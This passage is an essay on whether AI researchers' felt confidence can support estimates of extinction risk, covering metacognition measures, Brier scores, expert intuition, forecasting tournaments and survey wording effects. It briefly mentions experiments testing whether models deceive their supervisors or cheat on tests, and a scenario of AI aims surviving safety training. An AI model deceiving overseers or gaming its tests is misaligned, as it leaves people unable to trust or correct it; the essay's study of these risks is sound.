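Another response, set out in *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023), is to measure information, meaning how much somebody's confidence reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. An onlooker who knows only that a listener is right 84% of the time has 0.63 bits of uncertainty about any one answer, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Hearing "sure" or "not sure" from the ideal listener in the worked example removes about 0.08 bits on average, and hearing it from the listener with an M-ratio of 0.7 removes about 0.04. By this measure,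 the second listener's confidence is about half as good as the ideal listener's, while the M-ratio puts it at 70%.

Meyen, Göppert and Franz, in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, propose a score from 0 to 1, where 0 is the least information that confidence could carry at a given level of accuracy and 1 is the most. The score doesn't depend on bell curves, but they acknowledge that measures of this kind are harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (*Entropy*, 2025) tried such measures on a face-matching task. It is too early to say whether they are better than the M-ratio in practice. Knecht, Franz and Meyen, in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, plan to apply Rahnev's tests to the information-theoretic measures.

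### What a test of p(doom) would lack

All of these methods need many answers that somebody can mark right or wrong. On extinction, each researcher gives only one answer, and nobody can mark it. The methods also need a stable task. Guggenmos notes that mixing easy and hard questions can make people's metacognition look better than it is, because people can easily feel surer about the easy ones. Forecasts about AI vary enormously in difficulty, and forecasting the systems of 2020 is a different task from forecasting their successors.

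Rare events would make the type-2 false-alarm rate hard to estimate even if every outcome were known. Suppose a researcher considers 1,000 possible disasters, each with a probability of 1%, and says of each one that it won't happen. About 990 of these answers will be right and ten wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers the researcher felt sure about, so it would depend on only about ten answers, and feeling sure about one more of them would raise it by about ten percentage points.

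The researcher could be tested on other questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain benchmark this year, and a record of such forecasts would be useful. But the two trivia tasks in Lund and colleagues' study are a reason not to assume that someone who is good at judging their own answers about benchmarks will be as good at judging their answers about extinction.

These experiments also measure felt certainty about an answer, whereas a p(doom) corresponds to felt likelihood. The two can coincide when the question has only two answers. A researcher who says "no catastrophe" with 90% confidence has in effect given a p(doom) of 10%. But a good M-ratio would show only that the researcher's surer answers tend to be right more often than their less sure ones, not that 90% was the right level of confidence rather than 99%. Ben's percentages were too low even though he could tell all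 his right answers from his wrong ones.

If the researcher's answer is instead the figure "10%", and they are asked how certain they feel about it, the type-2 table can't be filled in. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, and that forcing it onto open-ended factual questions gives an M-ratio near 1 whatever the quality of the confidence. Those questions at least have correct answers, whereas no outcome would show that 10% was the correct probability of extinction. If people are still here in 2037, a researcher who felt sure that the risk was 10% and a colleague who felt sure that it was 1% can both still believe they were right.

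## When intuitive confidence is well calibrated

No outcome can show that 10% was the right probability of extinction, but Ramsey thought a single degree of belief could still be reasonable or unreasonable. In the last part of *Truth and Probability* he assesses an opinion by the habit that produces it. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, quotes his example of someone who always concludes, on seeing a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome. Given this habit, Ramsey says, the person's degree of belief should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If 80% are, the person should be 80% confident.

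Ramsey applies the same standard to feelings. When an image of a past event comes with a feeling that it really happened, he says that confidence in the feeling should depend on how often the event had actually happened when people felt that way. He was therefore willing to treat a feeling as evidence, though he refused to measure a belief by one. If trouble has followed a nurse's unease in 30 cases out of 100, the nurse should be about 30% confident of trouble the next time the unease occurs, even if nobody knows what causes it.

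A researcher's unease about AI has no such record, and even the habit behind it is hard to identify. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% may be extrapolating from recent progress, distrusting powerful new technology or giving in to clever arguments, and these habits probably produce true predictions at different rates. By Ramsey's standard, 10% is the right credence if about one in ten predictions from the same habit are true, but this leaves open which predictions to count.

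### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Tang describes a problem for any standard that requires only calibration. A weather forecaster knows that it rains in Bali on 70% of days, so she announces a 70% chance of rain every day, whatever the sky looks like. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Tang instead requires that a credence match how often such beliefs are true when held on the same grounds, and that the person have no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. The forecaster fails this test on any day when she can see black clouds.

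The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, takes both calibration and informativeness into account. Score each event 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract this from the stated probability, square the difference and average the squares over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

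Calibration error and resolution both depend on grouping the days by the probability that the forecaster gave. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its days that were wet. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of wet days in each group and the share overall. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of wet days, and it is the same for every forecaster.

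Suppose three people forecast rain for the same 100 days in Bali, 70 of which turn out wet. Dewi gives a 70% chance of rain every day. Ketut gives 90% on 60 days, of which 54 are wet, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are wet. Wayan gives 100% on the days when Ketut gives 90%, and 10% on the days when Ketut gives 40%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
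|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewi | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ketut | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Wayan | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

Ketut's resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06. Wayan is badly overconfident but still scores better than Dewi, because resolution, like meta-d′, measures how well a forecaster tells cases apart. Anyone who knew Wayan's record could also correct the forecasts by reading 100% as 90% and 10% as 40%, but nobody could improve Dewi's forecasts this way. An intuition can therefore be useful even when the numbers people attach to it are wrong, if someone has kept a record of it.

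The Brier score is less useful for rare events. If ten out of 1,000 possible disasters happen, a forecaster who gave each of them 1% scores 0.0099, and one who gave each of them 0.01% scores 0.0100. The second forecaster's probabilities were 100 times too low, but the scores differ by only about 0.0001.

### When intuition is skilled

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report that they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They expected to because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuitions were remarkably good.

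Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. Other researchers in his tradition interviewed nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew. Through careful questioning, the researchers identified a range of signs the nurses were using, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

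Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, and he named this effect the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein explain the difference by two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Share prices fail the first condition, because any public information that could predict a price would already have changed it. Cues can be reliable without making the outcome certain, as in poker, where good players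 still lose many hands. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under particular conditions.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. He had a fairly regular environment, a lot of practice and excellent results, but the results were misleading because he was helping to cause the illness he predicted.

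Nobody can tell by introspection whether the two conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein say that "there is no subjective marker" that separates correct intuitions from those that come from a poor rule of thumb. They think confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, rather than on its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can produce a strong conviction. This fits Koriat's finding that people are surest of the popular answer even when it is wrong. Still, on many laboratory tasks people feel surer when they are right, so felt confidence has some value. Finding out whether a particular task is one of those requires examining the task and the person's history with it.

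### Forecasters with and without feedback

Someone who gives a probability of rain every day sees about 3,650 outcomes in ten years, while someone who forecasts political events ten years ahead waits that long for the first. The results are about what Kahneman and Klein would predict. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked American rain forecasts in the 1970s, they found the stated probabilities close to the actual frequencies. For example, it rained on roughly 30% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 30% chance. Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic forecasts from experts for many years, found that about 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they had called certain didn't.

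Tetlock's experts were also no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, and ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They may be right, but the experts' failure alone doesn't show it, because people who rarely learn whether their long-range forecasts came true would do badly even if there were regularities to learn.

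Even weather forecasters do well only on the things they practise, so they predict temperature and rain better than hail. Klein thinks they know this and tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because a wrong forecast has consequences for them.

### Calibration training

If practice with feedback makes weather forecasters well calibrated, training might do the same for other people. In experiments published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people up to eleven sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks but not to two others.

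Training has also helped with real forecasts. In a four-year series of tournaments on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6–11%. However, the forecasts covered months rather than decades, and a better Brier score may reflect better resolution rather than better calibration.

Unsurprisingly, calibration carries over poorly from one subject to another. Suppose someone learns from trivia questions that they are right only 75% of the time when they feel 90% sure, and starts saying 75% instead. They have learned to convert a feeling about trivia into a probability. On a subject they know well, they might be right 95% of the time when they have the same feeling, so the correction would make their calibration worse. On Koriat's deceptive questions, they would need a far larger correction.

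Less is known about calibration over long horizons. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a couple of years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cautions that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over the periods that matter for existential risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

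The institute tried to combine short-range and long-range forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from under one in a million to 37%. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast many of the same questions, explained their reasoning and had four months to change each other's minds, with prize money for persuasive arguments.

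The median AI specialist gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster 0.38%, so the specialists' odds were about eight times as high. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought. They suggest that such support is easier to find when the prospect of an embarrassing outcome is more distant, and note that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

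Who took part may also matter. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The specialists who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. For four AI benchmarks among them, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

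| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each column as one forecaster's predictions, the Brier scores are 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both would have done much better by saying 50% every time. But the four surprises about AI progress are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because whatever made the systems better at one test probably helped with the others.

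The specialists' better forecasts on AI don't necessarily make them more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and on clean energy the specialists did worse. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did. That helped them on AI, but it may have been optimism about their own subject as much as insight.

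The institute also checked whether people who did well on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that short-range skill is unrelated to long-range judgement, because the 38 questions were a poor test of skill. Many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. Still, the near-zero correlations mean that neither side can cite its tournament record to support its p(doom).

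The surprise about AI progress should still raise the low estimates somewhat. The superforecasters had said that their probability of extinction from AI would more than quadruple if they learned that transformative or human-level AI would arrive by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they put the chance of human-level AI by that date at 13%. A superforecaster who now thinks it much more likely should, by their own reasoning, have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.38% towards something above 1.5%.

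### Forecasts that resolved in 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters have done better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI, forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
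| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from a medium to a high rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which it did. They were fairly accurate when they could extend a trend, and much less accurate about effects on the world. This gives some support to Kahneman and Klein, since test scores have been rising regularly and new ones come out every few weeks.

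The respondents were hardly sceptical, since three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, reports in Planned Obsolescence that even her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. People who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so one year of forecasts gave little evidence about which group had the more accurate view of the next ten years.

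AI's progress in mathematics then surprised people again. In August and September 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved. The experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Two months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

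One such event doesn't prove a forecast of 10% wrong. Some of the panel also gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years, which has nothing to do with what AI can do. But most of the large errors about AI's abilities have been underestimates. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

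### What researchers learn from experiments

AI researchers could reply that their intuitions come from better practice than any tournament offers. They constantly predict whether a training run will fail, how much a larger model will improve, or whether a fix will stop a model from cheating on its tests, and they often learn the answer within days. If the behaviour of these systems is regular, this is the kind of environment in which Kahneman and Klein expect skilled intuition to develop. Some of the experiments also bear fairly directly on catastrophe, such as those that test whether a model will deceive the people supervising it.

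Kahneman and Klein would probably accept most of this but still not trust the resulting p(doom). They think professional skill is usually "fractionated", meaning that people are expert at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar. Auditors are good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging how a company will do but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks this is one source of the illusion of validity, because the good feedback people get on short-term questions makes them confident about long-term ones too.

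The researcher's skill helps more when it covers more of the uncertainty. Suppose a catastrophe requires that AI systems develop dangerous aims that survive safety training, and that companies and governments then fail to stop them. Without any experience, a researcher might put the first step at 20% to 40%, and the second, given the first, at 1% to 50%. Multiplying the two gives a probability of catastrophe between 0.2% and 20%. If years of experiments allow the researcher to settle on 30% for the first step, the range only shrinks to 0.3–15%. Even if their intuition about models were excellent, their p(doom) would still depend mostly on a judgement about institutions, for which they have had no such practice. Someone who thinks that institutions will certainly fail, or that the technical problem decides everything, would give the researcher's skill much more weight.

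Direct feedback on the whole question has so far provided almost no evidence about whose estimate is right. If one researcher gives catastrophe a 10% chance over the next ten years, spread evenly, and another gives it 0.01%, the first expects five safe years with a probability of about 95% and the second with almost 100%. An onlooker who initially thought them equally likely to be right, and then saw five safe years, should put the second researcher's chance of being right at only 51%. But both researchers will have spent those five years correctly expecting no catastrophe, which could easily make the second feel much more than 51% sure of being right.

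The lack of feedback is as much a reason to doubt confident low estimates as confident high ones. A researcher who feels certain that the risk is negligible has no more practice at recognising a coming catastrophe than one who feels that it is near. Predicting no change was hard to beat in the tournament, and it has always been right about human extinction, but that record would be the same whether the risk in the next decade was 0.01% or 10%.

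## Whether feeling can tell small probabilities apart

The years without a catastrophe fit a 0.01% risk about as well as a 1% risk, so a researcher who gives one figure rather than the other must be relying on something else. If they rely on how likely the catastrophe feels, 1% has to feel different from 0.01%. The choice of figure matters because a 1% risk of extinction means a hundred times as many expected deaths as a 0.01% risk.

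### Seven levels of felt likelihood

Nobody knows how many levels of felt likelihood a person can tell apart, but seven is a reasonable guess. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified tones, tastes and other simple stimuli one at a time. People could usually identify about seven levels without confusing them, though the number ranged from three to fifteen depending on the stimulus.

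How well seven levels can distinguish small probabilities depends on where the levels lie. The table shows two even spacings, one in probability from 0 to 1 and one in log-odds, covering probabilities from one in a million to 999,999 in a million.

| Level | Even steps in probability | Even steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–14% | 0.0001–0.005% |
| 2 | 14–29% | 0.005–0.27% |
| 3 | 29–43% | 0.27–12% |
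| 4 | 43–57% | 12–88% |
| 5 | 57–71% | 88–99.73% |
| 6 | 71–86% | 99.73–99.995% |
| 7 | 86–100% | 99.995–99.9999% |

If felt confidence has only about seven levels, spaced evenly in probability, then 0.01%, 1% and 10% all feel the same. If the levels are spaced evenly in log-odds, each covers a factor of about 50 in the odds, and 1% feels different from 0.01%. But 1% still feels the same as 10%, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% feels the same as the median AI specialist's 3%. A 20% chance also feels the same as an 80% chance, which is hard to believe. Real feelings probably have more levels in the middle of the range, but with only about seven in total, that leaves fewer for small probabilities.

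### How people weigh small probabilities

The best-known evidence about small probabilities comes from choices between gambles. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people don't weigh an outcome by its probability p but by a decision weight w(p). In 1992 they estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students, using the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

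If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.69, a 10% chance of a loss is weighted as if it were 17%, a 1% chance as 4%, and a 0.01% chance as 0.17%. A 1% chance therefore gets about 23 times the weight of a 0.01% chance, instead of 100 times.

That factor is an extrapolation, because the smallest probability in the experiment was 1%. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that people tend either to overweight very unlikely events or to ignore them altogether, and no smooth curve describes somebody who switches between the two. Also, a decision weight measures how much a probability influences a choice, which is different from how likely the outcome feels. The students knew that a probability was 1% because the experimenters had told them, so their choices don't show how likely the outcome felt to them.

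Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney came closer to felt likelihood in 2012. They found much the same distortion when people estimated frequencies, such as the share of dots of one colour in a display, as when they chose between gambles. In their model, a person treats the probability p as if it were π(p), where

log-odds of π(p) = γ × log-odds of p + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p₀

Here p₀ is the one probability that the person doesn't distort, and a γ below 1 pulls all the others towards it. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu had earlier fitted an equivalent formula to the choices of ten people. The median γ was 0.44, with a p₀ of about 39%. With those values, people treat 1% as if it were about 9%, and 0.01% as if it were about 1.3%.

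This kind of compression matters because feelings vary. If they were perfectly steady, anyone who knew the formula could undo it. Suppose a researcher's felt log-odds vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. Without compression, 1% and 0.01% are 4.6 units apart, and someone who knew only today's feeling could tell which of the two probabilities had produced it about 99% of the time. With a γ of 0.44, they are 2 units apart, and that person would be right about 84% of the time. The standard deviation is invented, and nobody seems to have measured it for forecasts about AI, but 84% accuracy would still be useful.

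In 2020 Zhang, Xiangjuan Ren and Maloney proposed a less encouraging model, in which people can represent only a limited range of log-odds and the limits shift with the task. It fitted both gambles and frequency estimates better than eleven alternatives. If it also holds for forecasts, every probability below the lower limit feels the same, and no formula can recover the difference. We don't know whether 0.01% lies below that limit for a researcher thinking about AI.

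### Rare events described and experienced

People also react differently to a rare event depending on whether they have read about it or experienced it. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the options, 36% took the gamble. Of those who instead learned about the options by drawing as many sample outcomes from each as they liked, 72% did. People seemed to give the larger loss more weight than its 10% probability warranted when they had read about it, and less when they had learned about it by sampling.

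Much of the difference came from small samples. People typically drew seven or eight times from each option, and somebody who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In 2018 Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined studies with more than 6,000 participants and confirmed that small samples were the largest cause. But some difference remained even when people had seen the outcomes about as often as their probabilities implied.

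AI researchers have both kinds of information. They have read descriptions of catastrophe, some of them detailed, and they have worked with AI for years without experiencing one. If the experimental results apply to them, a researcher's sense of the risk may be too high after reading a scenario and too low after a month of uneventful work, so no single correction would fix both errors.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

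If people had a definite feeling of how likely extinction is, they should give roughly the same answer in any format. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked them to complete "a 1 in X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to about 1 in 15 million.

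The second answer is about 750,000 times lower than the first, a gap of 13.6 units in log-odds. Changing the format therefore moved the typical answer from the public by slightly more than the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament participants' forecasts of AI extinction. Those participants had argued over the question for months.

The format of each question probably shaped its answers. Most people give percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. With "1 in X", they can easily add three more zeros. But the follow-up also gave examples of rare events, so the format may not be the only cause. The result suggests that many respondents had nothing more definite in mind than "very unlikely" and took the size of the number from the question. It does not show that the lower answer was the sincere one.

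Practised forecasters may be steadier. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
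| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts use figures well below 1%, and they sensibly give higher figures for faster progress. Their main reason is that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Someone can infer from this that the risk must be several times higher under rapid progress than under slower progress, even if the two risks feel the same.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The latest was in 2024, but the 2023 results are still the ones commonly used, and Kauk compared language models with them as recently as November 2026. The 2023 survey randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction, to test the effect of wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues,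 adds how many people gave at least 10%. The last row comes from a separate question, which asked everyone to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task.

| Outcome | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
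| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. One explanation is that mentioning loss of control brings a particular story to mind. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the answers. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%. The share who did so was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about loss of control, a difference that could be chance.

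The last row is harder to dismiss. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists, so the answers should if anything be higher than in the first row. Yet the mean was only a little over half that of the first row. People may have assigned less to the worst outcome because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them neutral or good.

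Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thinks that merely asking such questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The lower mean in the last row, where extinction is only an example within one of five options, gives him some support, but the unchanged median of 5% does not.

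AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that the 5% median didn't result from worried people volunteering in large numbers. But for many of those who had hardly considered the question, 5% may simply be the number they write for something unlikely but serious. The *FAQ* also raises the possibility that people who say 5% mean something more like 0.01%, and the public's answers in "1 in X" form make this hard to dismiss.

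Question format also affects forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a date, and gave the others a date and asked for a probability. The date by which this was judged 50% likely was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that its audience may have given much higher figures than the AI researchers had partly because one group chose a range and the other wrote in a number.

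When people answered in percentages, changes of wording moved the typical answer by a factor of two at most. That would matter little to somebody choosing between 1% and 0.01%. The very large effect came from switching to a format other than percentages, which the AI researchers were never asked to do.

### 299 forecasts without an event

A researcher might hope to learn what a faint feeling of danger is worth by keeping a record. Suppose they note every occasion on which something feels as unlikely as an AI catastrophe does, write "1%" beside it, and wait. If the true rate is 1% and the forecasts are independent, the chance that none of n events happens is 0.99^n. This falls below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, when

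n > ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

A researcher needs 299 forecasts in a row without an event before "1%" starts to look implausible. If 1% is correct, the chance of seeing no event in 100 forecasts is still 37%. Testing "0.01%" the same way would take 29,956 forecasts.

The result would also be fragile, because a single borderline case that the researcher could score either way would reverse it. If none of 299 forecast events happens, that record is about 20 times as probable if the true rate is 0.01% as if it is 1%. If one of them happens, the record is about five times as probable at 1% as at 0.01%.

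Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because the outcomes of three hundred forecasts about AI systems in the same two years would share many causes, as the tournament's four benchmark surprises probably did. The researcher could instead collect forecasts from many fields, perhaps about epidemics, bridges and elections. They would then learn how often the feeling precedes trouble in general, which is useful for AI only if the feeling precedes trouble about as often there.

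### Comparisons and smaller steps

People can also judge a small probability by comparing it with others, though. Miller's limit applies to identifying one stimulus at a time, and people can detect far smaller differences when they compare two tones. A researcher could likewise compare an AI catastrophe with a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row (0.8%) and thirteen times in a row (0.012%), and would only need to feel which is closer in probability.

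Some evidence suggests that comparisons help people tell small probabilities apart. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman told people about a chemical plant with a small annual risk of causing deaths. People who saw a risk of 1 in 100,000 judged the plant about as dangerous as people who saw 1 in 10 million. They became sensitive to the difference when the experimenters gave them fairly rich comparisons with more familiar risks, such as those of car accidents. The panel's median forecasts for AI catastrophe and for catastrophe from any cause were also in the right order. The Forecasting Research Institute puts them at 10% and 15% for 2100, assuming rapid progress.

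But a comparison can supply the answer instead of helping someone find it. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. Those first told that road accidents killed about 50,000 gave higher estimates for most other causes than those first told that electrocution killed about 1,000. Both groups overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as stroke, so people's sense of known rare events is distorted too. The rare events the institute mentioned in its follow-up survey may have pulled the public's answers down in the same way. A researcher who compares AI with coin tosses avoids the distortion about known events, since the probabilities of the tosses are exact, but has to know what thirteen heads in a row feels like, and most people would have to calculate that it is much less likely than seven.

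Dividing the catastrophe into steps looks more promising. Suppose it requires four steps, each equally likely once the earlier ones have happened. A total probability of 1% then means about 32% for each step, and a total of 0.01% means 10% for each. Someone with only seven levels of felt confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 1, can tell 32% from 10%. If each step feels like level three, between 29% and 43%, the total is between 0.7% and 3.4%. If each feels like level one, below 14%, the total is below 0.04%. If the same person judged the catastrophe as a whole, both totals would fall in level one, and they could say only that the probability was below 14%.

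Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that breaking a problem into parts and multiplying made people's estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, and often less accurate otherwise. The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, and a value of 0.01% would be extreme. However, the people in their study estimated quantities that could be looked up, rather than probabilities of unique events.

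How someone breaks a catastrophe into parts can also change the total probability they give it. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a random death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Listing more routes to an AI catastrophe will probably raise a researcher's total in the same way. Listing more steps along one route tends to lower it, because people easily forget to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Four steps judged 32% likely each multiply to 1%, but if the fourth is 80% likely once the first three have happened, the total is 2.6%.

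Breaking a small probability into steps helps only as far as felt confidence can tell probabilities apart at each step. A researcher who has seen many models trained may still have little feel for how governments would respond.

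## Worry and dread as signs of probability

A researcher who can't tell by feel whether a catastrophe has a probability of 1% or 0.01% may still be sure that it worries them. If people worry more about likelier things, the researcher could use the worry as a clue to their credence.

Worry is uneasy thinking that keeps returning to something bad that might happen, and dread is a stronger fear of something to come. Felt likelihood differs from both because the outcome needn't be bad, as when rain feels very likely to someone who doesn't mind getting wet. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, call emotions such as worry and dread anticipatory because people feel them while thinking about the risk. Anticipated emotions are those people expect to feel later, such as regret over a lost bet.

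People can worry a great deal about things they think very unlikely. *Everyday anxious doubt* (Vazard, 2022) describes Sylvia, who is driving to work when it occurs to her that she may have left the stove on. She thinks it is almost certainly off, doesn't turn back and would be very surprised to find it on, but she keeps worrying until she has evidence that it is off. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that her credence that the stove is on is too low to explain her worry, and that anxiety causes it.

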